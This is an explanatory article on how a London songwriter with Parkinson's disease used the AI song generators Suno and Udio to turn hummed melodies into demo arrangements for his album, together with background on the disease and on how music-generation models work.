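# How a musician with Parkinson's disease used AI to finish an album

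## Parkinson's disease, song demos and AI song generators

Samuel Smith is a singer-songwriter in London whose Parkinson's disease has largely ended his guitar playing. In *AI is splitting the music world*, Hasnath (2026) reported for the Associated Press in late May that Smith had hummed melodies into his phone and uploaded them to the AI song generators Suno and Udio. He then played the resulting arrangements to the musicians who recorded "Horizon", one of eight tracks on his second album, *The Art of Letting Go*. The arrangements were a guide for those players, and Smith says he never meant them for the finished record.

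### What the disease does to a guitarist

Parkinson's is a progressive brain disorder in which nerve cells in the substantia nigra, a small region of the midbrain, die over many years. These cells make dopamine, a chemical messenger, and deliver it to the basal ganglia, structures that help start movements and set their size and speed. The brain compensates for a long time, so a person who first notices a stiff shoulder or a dragging foot has usually lost a large share of these cells already. The standard drugs relieve the symptoms but do not stop the cells from dying.

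Doctors call the effects on movement motor symptoms, and the defining one is slowness. Movements also shrink as the person repeats them, so handwriting gets smaller along the line and steps get shorter. Stiffness comes from muscles that stay tense when the person tries to relax them. Tremor, the symptom most people know, is typically a shake of four to six beats a second that is worst when the hand is at rest and often eases when the person uses it. Some patients never have a tremor. Many people with Parkinson's also have fatigue that is out of proportion to the day's effort and that rest does not reliably cure.

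Parkinson's can make the guitar very hard to play. One hand presses the strings against the neck, with each fingertip within a few millimetres of its place, and changes position for every new chord in a fraction of a second. The other hand picks or strums with small, quick, even movements, hundreds of them in a single song. In one standard test for Parkinson's, the patient taps forefinger against thumb ten times, as wide and as fast as possible, while the doctor watches for taps that slow down, get smaller or stall. Picking is similar, but the player has to keep it up for four minutes and in time with other people.

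A player may lose a fast passage while still buttoning shirts and carrying shopping without much trouble, because a late or undersized movement matters less in everyday tasks than in music, where listeners hear it at once. The disease usually starts on one side of the body, but that is little help to a guitarist, who needs both hands. Chords buzz or arrive late if the fretting hand is affected first, and the rhythm suffers if it is the picking hand. Smith spent more than a year on the album, and he told Hasnath that tremor, stiffness and fatigue wore down his playing during that time.

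Medication can restore much of this for a time. The main drug is levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. Dopamine itself would not work as a pill because it cannot pass from the blood into the brain. Patients take levodopa with a second drug that keeps the body from converting it before it reaches the brain. Half of the levodopa leaves the blood within about an hour and a half, but in the first years a few doses a day often bring steady relief because the surviving nerve cells store the dopamine and release it gradually.

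As more cells die, that reserve shrinks, and movement begins to follow the level of levodopa in the blood. Patients speak of "on" time, when a dose is working, and "off" time, when slowness and stiffness return before the next dose is due. Doctors call this pattern wearing off. Meals can make it worse, since protein competes with levodopa for the same route into the brain, and a stomach that empties slowly can delay a tablet's effect. Too much of the drug causes involuntary writhing movements, which, like stiffness, make it hard to fret notes. Smaller and more frequent doses, additional drugs, infusion pumps and brain implants can all lengthen "on" time, but few people with advanced disease have steady control of their symptoms throughout the day.

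A musician with Parkinson's may therefore play decently at eleven and be unable to hold a chord at one. This makes practice hard to plan and recording sessions even harder, because the studio and other players are booked for fixed hours.

The voice often weakens too, because the same shrinking of movement affects the muscles used for breathing and those of the vocal cords, tongue and lips. Speech typically becomes soft and breathy, with little rise and fall. Estimates of how many patients have speech or voice problems vary with the test and the stage of the disease, but they commonly fall between 70 and 90 percent. Many patients do not notice at first, because they feel that they are speaking at normal volume, and they wonder why people keep asking them to repeat themselves. Singers tend to lose loudness, long notes and their highest and lowest notes first.

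Humming needs no words and little volume, only a tune that a listener or a piece of software can follow. Smith could still sing, and did so on his own album, but getting his songs into the studio depended on having a usable voice after his hands had begun to fail. Someone who lost their voice first would have needed another method.

### From the writer's guitar to the record

Smith works in Americana, a mix of country, folk and blues. Songwriters in this genre usually begin a song with an instrument in hand, trying different chords as they sing. Much of the song's character, including its pace and rhythmic feel, comes from how the writer's hands move at this stage, and the writer may never put it into words.

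The next step is the demo, a rough recording that shows musicians or a producer how a song should go and isn't meant for release. It can be one voice and one guitar recorded on a phone, or a fuller home production with bass and drums. It establishes the song's key, speed, order of sections and general mood. The producer, whose job is roughly that of a film director, listens to the demos, helps choose the songs and decides which instruments should play on each. To play those parts, the producer often brings in session musicians, who are paid to play on other people's recordings.

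Good session musicians may hear a song for the first time on the morning they record it, write down the chords and finish a performance within a few takes. They also invent much of what they play, which is a large part of why producers hire them. A demo therefore has to convey the intention without specifying every note, and it has to do so quickly because everyone in the room is being paid for their time.

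A songwriter who can no longer play guitar loses a way to find the song, because it is hard to judge a chord without hearing it under the tune, and a way to show the song to other people. The substitutes all have drawbacks. The writer can hire a guitarist to play the demo, but must first explain the song without being able to play it. Written notation works for people who read and write it, but many songwriters don't. Recording software lets a user enter notes one at a time with a mouse, which is slow for anyone and worse with a tremor.

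Singing without accompaniment is still an option, and it may be enough for a song with lyrics, since the words convey the mood and a good producer can guess at the chords. It makes the poorest demo for an instrumental, which has no words, because humming conveys the melody but almost nothing about what should surround it. "Horizon", the track for which Smith turned to the song generators, is an instrumental, though Hasnath does not say whether that was the reason.

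### Suno and Udio

A song generator is software that turns a text description, lyrics or an uploaded recording into music that sounds recorded. Lazarus (2026) writes in *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music* that the user types a prompt and gets a complete song back in seconds. At Suno's headquarters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Newsday watched two people type "Afrobeat, flute, drums, 90 beats per minute", get a rhythm track, and then adjust it with editing tools. The software can do this because its model has learned what music sounds like from training data, a very large collection of recordings.

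AI song generators need only a prompt, but users can also paste in their own lyrics or upload a recording of a tune for the generator to build on. Smith's method relies on this audio upload function. The result can include singing, harmonies and a full band.

Suno also offers up to twelve "stems", according to its home page, *AI Music Generator*. These are separate audio files for the different parts of a song, aligned in time so that they open together in ordinary recording software. This is convenient for demos because a songwriter who likes the generated bass but hates the drums can mute just the drums.

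In August 2026, the same page listed ten free songs a day, or up to 500 a month on the paid Pro plan. Smith told Hasnath that a convincing demo often took "50, 100, 150 attempts". If each attempt counts as one song, a single demo would take five to fifteen days on the free plan, while a month of the Pro plan would cover at least three demos. On Udio, audio upload came with the $10-a-month tier in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s mobile app launches on iOS*.

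Suno is the older and much larger of the two companies. Mikey Shulman, its chief executive, co-founded it in 2022. In *Introducing v6*, Shulman (2026) announced in September 2026 a new generation of models that accept text, voice memos, images and video, and that can change one lyric or one section of a song without changing the rest. Smith couldn't use these models because they came out months after his album. Shulman also said that Suno would retire its earlier models, so a songwriter who tries to copy Smith's method now will be using different software.

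Former Google DeepMind researchers built Udio, which is owned by Uncharted Labs. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, wrote an Oxford doctorate on how people after the Second World War responded to the fear that machines would take their livelihoods. When it launched in April 2024, Udio could turn a text prompt into a polished track in under 40 seconds, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on ‘walled gardens’ in AI music*.

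The large record companies sued both firms that June. When Udio settled with Universal Music Group in October 2025, Sanchez told users in *A New Era of Music* that downloads would stop the same day. That makes Udio far less useful for demos, because a songwriter cannot load the result into recording software or send the file to a producer. Water & Music's *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck* describes the company's next product as a way for everyday fans, rather than professional artists or producers, to remix and cover songs they like.

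More than 100 million people have used Suno at some point, according to a company figure that Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) repeated in September. That total includes people who made one song and never returned. Varvaris (2026), in *Suno Confirms Breach That Reportedly Impacted 55.3 Million Users*, has since reported that records leaked in a data breach held more than 55 million unique email addresses. The leaked records may not cover every user, so they neither confirm nor refute the company's number, but they do put the audience in the tens of millions at least.

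The number of paying customers is a more reliable measure of regular use. In February 2026, Suno had more than 2 million, about one for every fifty people who have tried it, and had passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue. Investors valued the company at $5.4 billion in June. In July 2026, Lazarus put Suno's output at 7 million tracks a day. The Statesman gave the same figure for September 2025, so it is probably out of date and may well be too low.

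Fewer figures are available for Udio. Soon after its launch, it was producing about 864,000 tracks a day. *Udio*, a help page from the distributor MassiveMusic, lists about 5 million active users without citing a source.

Very few of these people are making demos for a band. Amy Wu Martin, who led Menlo Ventures' investment in Suno, makes songs on it for her son, and told Lazarus that the appeal is making something for one's own enjoyment, with no audience in mind. Sanchez told Music Business Worldwide that more than 90 percent of Udio's users ask for a song in the style of a favourite artist or song. Smith, by contrast, wanted a recording that sounded like his own music, which other people would then replace with their playing.

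Some other working songwriters also use AI song generators. Ali Gatie told Axios he tried Suno several years ago out of curiosity and thought little of it. He went back as the software improved and now uses it to turn rough ideas into demos before finishing the songs with his producers.

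## How Samuel Smith made "The Art of Letting Go"

Smith learned the guitar at 13 from his uncle George Smith, a professional musician who played around Weston-super-Mare and Bristol in the 1970s and 1980s. Music stayed a sideline while Samuel Smith worked as a journalist at the BBC and later as a director at Freuds, a communications firm in London. In *Parkinson's diagnosis motivates musician to record with heroes*, a 2023 BBC report on his first album, he said he had "no connections in the music industry".

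In December 2020, when Smith was 44, a neurologist told him that he had Parkinson's. A few weeks later, Smith looked down at his arm and found that he couldn't play, he told MNR Journal. He could no longer tap his foot in time to music either, according to Total Ntertainment, and he had a stiff, painful shoulder and broken sleep.

Smith regained some of his ability to play after a few months of medication. On five pills a day, he could strum again, which he told the BBC was "like being pulled out from underwater". He didn't count on the improvement lasting. He stayed up writing songs at his home in Weston-super-Mare, recorded them on his phone, and worked out new ways of playing that his hands could manage. He wanted his two sons, who were 4 and 17 in May 2026, to know what he had sounded like at his best. The younger son was born after the diagnosis.

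### The first album, made without AI

Friends and family told Smith that these were the best songs he had written and that he should record them properly. He sent messages to strangers on Twitter and Instagram and by email. Sam Lakeman, a producer with a studio in Frome, Somerset, told the BBC that he usually has to turn such requests down. But he liked the songs, and his grandfather had had Parkinson's. Lakeman's wife, the Irish folk singer Cara Dillon, heard Smith recording and offered to sing backing vocals.

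Smith then wrote a list of his favourite players in the world and emailed them too. The fiddler Stuart Duncan answered "I'm in". The mandolin player Sierra Hull recorded three tracks in a Nashville studio. Ron Block, who plays banjo in Alison Krauss's band, also agreed, as did Matt Rollings, a pianist who has recorded with Johnny Cash and Willie Nelson. MNR Journal counted fifteen artists from Britain and the United States, with 27 Grammys among them.

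Duncan, Hull and Rollings recorded their contributions remotely, according to Folk Alley's *Hear the Best New Folk Music with Fresh Cuts Friday*. For remote recording, a player receives a recording of the song so far, plays along with it in a studio elsewhere and sends the new part back. The player can hear the chords, the pace and the singer's phrasing, so they need little explanation.

Smith's own guitar playing was the weak point, because he couldn't know whether his hands would work on a given day. His cousin Charlie, George's son and a 22-year-old musician, learned every guitar part and stood by to take over. This safeguard was sensible, but it depended on Smith being well enough to invent the parts on a guitar, an ability he would later lose.

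*In the Springtime* came out on 28 June 2023, with all proceeds going to the charity Parkinson's UK. Samuel Smith, then 46, told MNR Journal that it might be his last chance to make a record. His uncle George Smith sang backing vocals on the album and died some months after recording them, and Samuel dedicated it to him. The Times called it "unassumingly elegant" and said it could stand beside Robert Plant and Alison Krauss's *Raising Sand*, according to publicity text in the second album's listing at Proper Music (2026), a British record seller.

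Rollings told Smith that he felt a connection with the album, which Nashville session players joke happens with one record in forty.

### Writing songs without a guitar

Smith kept writing after the debut as the disease progressed. Rollings suggested recording the new songs in Nashville with first-rate players and became the album's producer. By the time of the sessions, Smith hadn't been able to play for months.

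On the first album, Smith needed someone like Charlie who could perform a finished guitar part if Smith had a bad day. Now Smith had tunes in his head but no guitar part for anyone to learn, so Charlie could no longer help in the same way. Smith described his choice to Hasnath as "Don't play, don't be creative, or find a way out".

Smith's solution started with recording himself on his phone, as he had done in Weston-super-Mare. Those earlier recordings were of songs he could already sing and play, but now he only hummed a melody for Suno or Udio to build on. He added lyrics he wrote himself and a prompt describing the instruments, mood and style he wanted.

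The software fills in whatever the hum and the prompt don't specify, and it does so differently each time. Most of the results were wrong, and a demo could take Smith 150 attempts. Listening to 100 three-minute attempts would take five hours, and he also did extensive editing. Hasnath doesn't describe the editing, so it is unclear whether Smith joined sections from different attempts, removed instruments or did something else.

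Smith wanted "something that sounds close to my music", so he could reject an arrangement that most listeners would have enjoyed because it didn't match what he had in mind. He no longer had two reliable hands for playing, but he still had the trained ear needed to judge an arrangement.

Smith could presumably have hummed the tunes to Charlie, or to any good guitarist, and asked for chords, then for something darker or slower until the chords suited him. He could probably have explained what he wanted faster to a person than to the software. But the guitarist would have to be free and well enough to work whenever Smith had an idea, and few people would willingly go through 150 rounds. The software was also available at any hour, and Smith had once written through the night.

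When he had a version he was happy with, he played it to the session musicians. He told Hasnath that he would say to them, "Here, that's what I'm thinking, that is what I'm hearing."

Neither Hasnath's report nor the label's publicity gives session dates. Udio stopped downloads at the end of October 2025, so if Smith brought a downloaded Udio file to the studio, he had most likely made the file by then, about seven months before the album came out.

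### The Nashville sessions

This time Smith was in the room, singing with musicians he had admired for decades. Jerry Douglas, who has won 16 Grammys, played dobro, a guitar with a metal resonator that the player lays flat and frets with a steel bar. Alison Brown played banjo, Bryan Sutton guitar and Viktor Krauss bass. Duncan was back on fiddle.

He and Rollings had both recorded Smith's songs before and knew roughly how he wrote. A producer who knows the writer can supply a lot that a demo leaves out. Smith was also there to answer questions and could sing a line if a player misunderstood it. The generated arrangements were one source of information among several, though for a tune without words they may well have been the main one.

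The album opens with "Good Times" and closes with "Won't Look Back", the only two tracks without a featured guest. Pau Figueres appears on "Lately", David Mead on "Shouldn't Be Here", Glen Phillips on "Deception" and Jonatha Brooke on "You Make It Easy". The guitarist Julian Lage, best known for jazz, plays on "Horizon" and on the title track, which also features the vocal trio Tiny Habits.

Compass Records, which Brown co-founded, released the album on 22 May 2026. Josey Records' *Art Of Letting Go* (2026), an American shop listing, gives the same date for the CD, while Proper Music listed it in Britain for 29 May. On the evening before the release, Smith was due to perform in New York with Rollings, Lage and Brown at Berklee's *Sound Health in Action* (2026), an event on music and Parkinson's. Hasnath confirms that he sang there.

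### "Horizon"

"Horizon", the sixth track, is the only one for which Hasnath describes an AI demo and the only one on which he describes Smith playing guitar.

Smith wrote the piece partly to fill out the album and partly in the hope that he could play it. He kept telling himself that if he brought something to the studio, "perhaps the clouds would part for a few minutes". Realistically, he would not be able to play it, so he needed the generated demo to show the other musicians how it went.

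In the studio his arm freed up for about ten minutes. It's impossible to say why, partly because Smith doesn't mention when he had last taken a dose. He used the time to record a guitar duet with his friend Lage, and calls the result "the last breath of my guitar playing".

Ten minutes in a recording studio would allow only two full takes of a four-minute piece, with a couple of minutes left for tuning and a false start. A group still working out the chords could have used all of it before recording anything. A demo that had already taught the players the piece would have helped a lot, but this is an inference. Hasnath reports the demo and the duet without saying that the demo made the duet possible, and Lage might have picked up the tune in a few minutes anyway.

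The finished recording features Smith and Lage on guitar. Smith says he no longer needed the software once the musicians knew what he wanted.

The software let Smith go on composing but did not help him play. He played on "Horizon" because his arm happened to loosen during recording. Some of the publicity confuses the two. Fortune, for example, republished Hasnath's report under a headline about a guitarist who used AI "to keep playing after Parkinson's".

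### How much of the album involved AI?

Hasnath writes that Smith relied on song generators for "Horizon", one of the album's eight tracks. Compass Records, the label, gives a broader account on its sales page for *The Art of Letting Go*. It describes Smith humming melodies, uploading lyrics and entering prompts to share ideas with the musicians around him, but doesn't name a track. It also quotes Smith as saying, "I wouldn't have completed this record without it."

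| Account | What Smith used AI for | Lyrics | How much depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasnath | Demo arrangements for "Horizon" | Smith says he uploads his own | It lets him "keep writing" |
| Compass Records | Shaping ideas and sharing them with the musicians, on no particular track | Smith uploaded them | He would not have completed the record otherwise |
| Folk Alley | No mention of AI | No mention | Credits Rollings and the players with helping to convey Smith's vision |
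| Berklee | No mention of AI | No mention | No mention |

The lyrics are the most useful clue to whether Smith used a generator on other songs. "Horizon" has no words, so any lyrics he uploaded were for something else. They may have been for other songs on the album, songs he dropped, or songs he has written since. His comments to Hasnath would fit any of these, because he describes how he works now. Compass Records, however, includes the lyric uploads in its account of how this album came about. If that account is accurate, at least one of the sung tracks probably went through a generator as well.

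Hasnath writes that Smith relied on the generators for one track, which doesn't rule out his using them on others. Still, a reporter who singles out one track of eight has usually asked, or been told, how many used AI. My best reading of the two accounts is that AI was essential to the demo of "Horizon" and played a smaller part in one or more of the other songs, but nobody has published a track-by-track list that would confirm this.

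The AP's headline adds to the confusion. A forum user copied it on the day the report appeared, in *AI helped a musician with Parkinson's finish his new album* (andym, 2026). "Finish his new album" is closer to Smith's statement on the label's page than to the single instrumental described in the AP report.

Smith could perhaps have finished the album without AI. On the narrowest reading of Hasnath, he could have released the other seven tracks. His producer was a pianist, a cousin had once learned a whole album of his guitar parts, and Smith could still sing in tune, so somebody could have recorded "Horizon" as well. But Smith also says that AI "saved my songwriting", which is a claim about whether he would have kept writing at all. A musician who can no longer try out a chord may stop writing, even with talented friends to help. Only Smith is in a position to judge that, and even he can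 only guess what would have happened without AI.

Nearly everything known about the method comes from Smith himself. Hasnath quotes no one else who was at the sessions, and Compass Records quotes only Smith. Rollings told the BBC that Smith "embodies what it means to be an artist", but that was in 2023 and about the first album. Proper Music's listing reprints the label's passage on AI almost word for word, so it isn't an independent source. The label's co-founder played banjo on the record, so people there were well placed to know the facts, but they were writing to sell the album.

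Smith's central claim is easy to believe, even though he has spent his career in journalism and public relations and knows how to tell a story to the press. Many musicians detest Suno and Udio, and a songwriter in a genre that prizes hand-played instruments has little to gain by falsely claiming to depend on them. His statement that he didn't intend to use the AI audio in the finished track is more convenient for him, so it deserves a little more caution. It is still plausible, because he had Lage in the studio and no obvious use for a synthetic guitarist.

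It is harder to tell how many of the ideas in the generated music the musicians kept. A session player who hears a bass line or a chord change on a demo may copy it, improve it or ignore it, and the sound on the record would be human in every case. Comparing the "Horizon" demo with the finished track would show what the musicians kept, and Rollings could say how many other demos of this kind Smith brought with him.

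## How software turns a hummed tune into an arrangement

Suno and Udio publish little about how their models work. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) classes both as closed commercial systems and explains the methods of open research systems, whose developers publish papers and often release the models. All the basic methods it covers date from 2023 or earlier, and newer systems combine them in new ways. Suno and Udio probably also use some combination of these methods, but that is an inference.

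An open system compresses sound into a short code, produces new code that fits the user's prompt and tune, and turns the new code into sound.

### Compressing sound into tokens

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. At 32,000 measurements a second, thirty seconds of humming becomes 960,000 numbers. A model that wrote a song one number at a time would need that many steps to produce thirty seconds of music.

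Developers avoid this with a codec, a pair of neural networks trained together on real recordings. The encoder turns each short slice of sound into a few tokens, each of which is the number of an entry in a table of sound patterns that the codec learns during training. The decoder turns the tokens back into sound that closely resembles the original.

In a worked example from Modrzejewski and colleagues, the codec makes 50 slices a second and describes each with four tokens. Thirty seconds of audio therefore take 50 × 4 × 30 = 6,000 tokens instead of 960,000 numbers. The first token gives a rough match for the slice, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error. A length of 7.38 metres can be described in the same way, as 7 metres plus 0.4 metres minus 0.02 metres. Each token picks a pattern from its own table of 2,048, so the four tables hold only 8,192 patterns but allow about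 17.6 trillion combinations for every slice.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a publicly documented rival to Suno. Its newer codec uses one token for each slice of audio and 25 slices a second, so 6,000 tokens cover four minutes of music. The team trained the codec so that other networks could recover the lyrics and pitches from its tokens. The tokens hold most of the composition but little of the fine detail of the sound, which a separate model has to add later.

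Other systems skip the table and store each slice as a short list of decimal numbers. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an open song generator that keeps 64 numbers for each of 25 slices a second. The original stereo sound has 48,000 measurements a second in each of two channels. The compressed version has 1,920 times fewer time steps but only 60 times fewer numbers, because each slice needs 64 of them.

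### Predicting and denoising

Some software produces new music by predicting tokens in order, much as a chatbot predicts words. During training, the model receives the beginning of a song and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. After a very large number of adjustments, the model's predictions reflect regularities such as how a bass line tends to move under a chord change. To make a new song, the software picks a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the song ends.

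The other common method is denoising. Developers mix random noise into the compressed form of a recording and train a network to estimate what they added. Once the network can do this for both faint and heavy noise, the software can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until the result resembles music. Each step updates the whole excerpt, so a longer song needs more computing per step but not more steps.

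Speed matters to a songwriter who expects to reject most of the results. Gong and colleagues trained a faster version of their denoising model that needs 8 steps instead of 50. This version makes a four-minute track in about one second on an A100, a chip that data centres use for AI.

Both *ACE-Step 1.5* and Qwen-Music combine the two methods, using a prediction model to plan the song and then a denoising model to produce the sound. In ACE-Step, the plan includes the tempo, key, length and structure. This split suits songs, which need both planning to bring back a chorus after two minutes and detail over a few thousandths of a second to reproduce the scrape of a pick on a string.

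### Steering by text

A prompt works only if the model was trained on recordings with descriptions attached. Few recordings come with a description as detailed as "slow waltz, fingerpicked guitar, wistful", so developers use other AI models to write them. Gong and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro describe 5 million audio samples, trained their own captioning model on the results, and used it to label all 27 million samples in their collection.

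When a user types a prompt, a text encoder converts it into a list of numbers. Some encoders learn from recordings paired with descriptions, and training brings the numbers for each recording close to those for its description. Google's MuLan, one such encoder, learned from 44 million recordings. The generator takes the prompt's numbers as an extra input at every step, which makes the sounds it produces more likely to match the prompt.

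Many denoising systems then exaggerate the prompt's effect. They run the network with and without the prompt, and multiply the difference by a number called the guidance weight. If one number in the network's output is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a guidance weight of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.5. A higher weight makes the music follow the prompt more closely but makes the results less varied.

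Suno's advanced mode has a slider for how closely a song should match the style description and another for "weirdness", according to the investment research firm Contrary Research. The style slider may change something like the guidance weight, but this is a guess based on what the slider does.

### Steering by a hummed melody

A prompt cannot specify a tune. For that, the software needs the uploaded recording, and open systems usually start by measuring its pitch 50 or 100 times a second. Pitch depends on frequency, the number of times the sound wave repeats each second, measured in hertz (Hz). This formula converts a frequency f into a note number n:

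n = 69 + 12 log₂(f / 440)

The A above middle C has a frequency of 440 Hz and the MIDI note number 69. Doubling a frequency raises the note by an octave, which is twelve semitones, the smallest steps on a piano. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between two frequencies therefore gives the number of octaves between them.

A hum at 220 Hz, half of 440, is one octave lower, so its number is 69 − 12 = 57, or A3. For a hum at 247 Hz, the logarithm is about −0.833 and the formula gives 59.0, or B3, which is two semitones above A3. Both are ordinary pitches for humming. In *HumTrans* (2023), a collection of 56 hours of hums by ten music students and instrumentalists, most notes lie between 57 and 69.

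Real hums rarely match a note's exact pitch. A singer who aims for B3 but reaches only 240 Hz gets a MIDI note number of 58.51, which still rounds up to 59, or B. At 239 Hz the number is 58.43, which rounds down to 58, or B flat, so the software records the wrong note.

MusicGen, a 2023 model from Meta, helped establish melody conditioning, which uses a recorded tune to steer the output. It used a chromagram, a running record of how strongly each of the twelve note names sounds across all octaves. The Qwen Team tried chromagrams and found that they also picked up traces of the reference song's backing, so the new version followed the requested style less closely. This is a smaller problem for a songwriter in Smith's position, because a hum has no backing.

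Qwen-Music uses the pitch of the voice instead. It measures the pitch 50 times a second and takes the middle value of each group of eight measurements, which leaves just over six values a second. It rounds these to the nearest semitone and subtracts the middle pitch of the entire tune. If that middle pitch is A3, then A3 becomes 0 and B3 becomes +2. This keeps the shape of the tune but not its key, so someone can hum at a comfortable pitch and have the arrangement in another key. The process also removes vibrato, slides and most ornaments shorter than about a sixth of a second. A fiddle player who wanted these details could add them back in the studio.

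The software then has to make the new music follow this melody. Qwen-Music places the melody tokens between the text and the song, so the model can use the tune when predicting every part of the song. *SongEcho* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds small networks to the layers of an earlier version of ACE-Step. At each moment in the song, these networks use the hummed or sung pitch to scale and shift the numbers passing through the generator. The researchers trained only the added networks and left the original generator unchanged.

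*ACE-Step 1.5* uses a simpler method, compressing a reference recording to five codes a second. These codes are too coarse to preserve the original voice or instruments, but they keep what Gong and colleagues call the "melodic skeleton". The generator then builds new sound on that skeleton. It can also generate a full arrangement around a short motif.

Suno and Udio must extract some comparable information from an uploaded tune, since users can change its style and still recognise it. Neither company has said publicly whether its software measures pitch directly, uses coarse codes or does something else.

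### What a hum leaves open

A hum carries the tune, rhythm and phrasing, including which notes the singer holds and where they pause for breath or speed up, but almost no information about chords. *MIDI-Informed Singing Accompaniment Generation in a Compositional Song Pipeline* (2026) points out that musicians can harmonise one melody in many ways, and that a model with only the melody may produce backing that doesn't support the singer. The system in that paper therefore has another program suggest a chord sequence first.

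The number of possible chord sequences grows quickly with the length of the tune. The note A belongs to six ordinary major and minor chords: A major, A minor, D major, D minor, F major and F sharp minor. Each of the other notes also belongs to six. A tune of eight bars, with one main note and one chord in each, has 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible chord sequences. If all the chords must stay in one key, each note has three options and the total falls to 6,561. Most of these would sound aimless, but dozens might be good, and each would give the song a different mood.

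Without a guitar to try them on, Smith had to leave these choices to the software.

The hum also doesn't specify which instruments to use, although a prompt can name them. It doesn't determine what the bass should play, when the drums should enter, or whether the banjo should answer the tune or double it. Feel is even harder to specify. A drummer can play slightly behind the beat or right on top of it, and musicians hear the difference at once but don't have precise words for it.

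The song generator fills these gaps with whatever its training data made likely for that tune and prompt. *HAFM* (2026) describes a research system that writes backing for a recorded vocal in three passes, from the broad structure to fine detail in the sound. The first pass matters most for a demo because session musicians will replace the details. A songwriter will probably get a common chord sequence within a few attempts, but may need many more to get an unexpected chord in the third bar.

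### Turning the code back into sound

Once the code is complete, the decoder expands it into a recording. If the tokens already hold enough acoustic detail, this takes one pass. Qwen-Music needs more steps because its tokens describe the composition better than the sound. A denoising model adds the missing detail, and a decoder converts the result into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. A final network corrects errors before the software produces stereo audio at 48,000 samples a second.

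Systems that compress audio heavily have difficulty reproducing high frequencies and the left-right placement of instruments, so cymbals may sound metallic and the stereo image may blur. These flaws matter if the generated track is the finished product, but a bass player can still learn a part from it.

### Why every attempt is different

The same hum and prompt give different songs because both methods use randomness. A prediction model draws each token by chance, so one unlikely choice in the first bar can lead to a different arrangement. A denoising model starts with new random noise each time. If the software always chose the most probable option, its results would vary less, but a songwriter who disliked the first result would gain little from asking again.

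Simple probability shows why a convincing demo could take Smith as many as 150 attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of being acceptable, the chance that the first 100 all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one acceptable result |
|---|---|
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 150 | 78% |
| 300 | 95% |

The 1 percent is an illustration, since nobody has published Smith's real success rate. The attempts also weren't independent. A user learns which words in a prompt help, which should improve the odds. But if the software misreads the same note of a hum every time, another hundred attempts with that recording may all have the same fault, and it would be better to hum the tune again.

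Small improvements in the success rate save a lot of work. At 2 percent, 100 attempts would give an 87 percent chance of at least one success. According to Contrary Research, Suno returns two versions for each request, so 150 attempts could be 75 requests, depending on how Smith counted them.

### How well recent systems keep the tune

Researchers have mostly tested melody conditioning on cover songs, where the software must keep the tune of an existing song but change its style. Li and colleagues tested *SongEcho* by comparing the pitch of each new version with the original's at many points in the song. The pitches were within half a semitone of each other 70.8 percent of the time, compared with about 62 and 52 percent for two rival methods used with the same generator.

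The researchers then swapped the songs' style descriptions, so that the text often didn't match the tune. SongEcho's accuracy hardly changed, at 70.7 percent. In a listening test, 15 people with a musical background rated its melodic fidelity 3.6 out of 5, and 18 people without one rated it 3.9. Listeners could evidently recognise the tunes, but the musicians still heard mistakes.

All the songs in these tests came from AI generators. In *MPEcho*, Lee, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tested SongEcho on 131 Chinese traditional and pop songs and found a lower accuracy of 57.8 percent. Their own system scored between 38.8 and 62.4 percent, depending on the guidance method and settings, when they gave it the melody along with the sounds of the words. It scored 6.7 percent with only the words and their timing, so even imperfect melody conditioning makes a large difference.

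The Qwen Team included Suno in its tests. The team used 200 AI-made songs as references, half in English and half in Chinese, and measured the average distance in semitones between the old and new melodies. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each result from one to ten on how well it matched the requested genre and instruments.

| System | Melody error, in semitones | Genre match | Instrument match |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
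| Qwen-Music, melody given for each sung section | 1.48 | 5.92 | 7.55 |
| Qwen-Music, one melody for each type of section | 1.80 | 7.34 | 8.42 |
| Suno V5 | 1.87 | 7.14 | 8.35 |
| MiniMax Cover | 1.89 | 5.42 | 7.22 |
| Suno V5.5 | 2.00 | 8.27 | 9.14 |

The two Qwen-Music rows differ only in how much of the original melody the model received. When it received more, it reproduced the tune more accurately but followed the requested style less closely. Suno V5.5 had the largest melody error but best matched the requested genre and instruments. A songwriter with a fixed tune might prefer a more accurate melody, even if the style matched less well.

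An average error of two semitones may be less serious than it sounds, because it could come from five perfect notes and a sixth that is an octave off. The team stretched the melodies in time to line them up before comparing them, so most timing mistakes didn't count. It also ran the test on the same simplified form of melody that Qwen-Music takes as input, which may have favoured the team's own system.

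Software appears to handle harmony worse than melody. *A Diagnostic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Cover Songs* (Liang, 2026) rated 30 covers that six systems made from five songs. The melody was acceptable in 47 percent of them and the harmony in only 23 percent. More than half had severe harmony errors, such as chords that clashed with where the phrase was heading. Six covers had severe harmony errors even though they stayed acceptably in key.

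The averages hide large differences between systems. MiniMax and Mureka, the two commercial systems in the test, scored 4.0 and 3.8 out of 5 for harmony, while the four research systems scored between 1.0 and 2.8. The sample is small, and Liang, the only rater, works for an AI music company. The test didn't include Suno or Udio. Still, the result is plausible, because software can copy the tune from a hummed recording but has to find the chords itself.

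None of these experiments used a hum as the reference. A hum is easier to analyse than a finished song because there are no drums or guitars to separate from the voice, but its pitch is less steady and it has no words to mark the sections. Instrumentals such as "Horizon" differ even more from the test material. SongEcho was built for sung covers, and Qwen-Music leaves sections without lyrics out of its melody plan.

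### What Suno and Udio offer now

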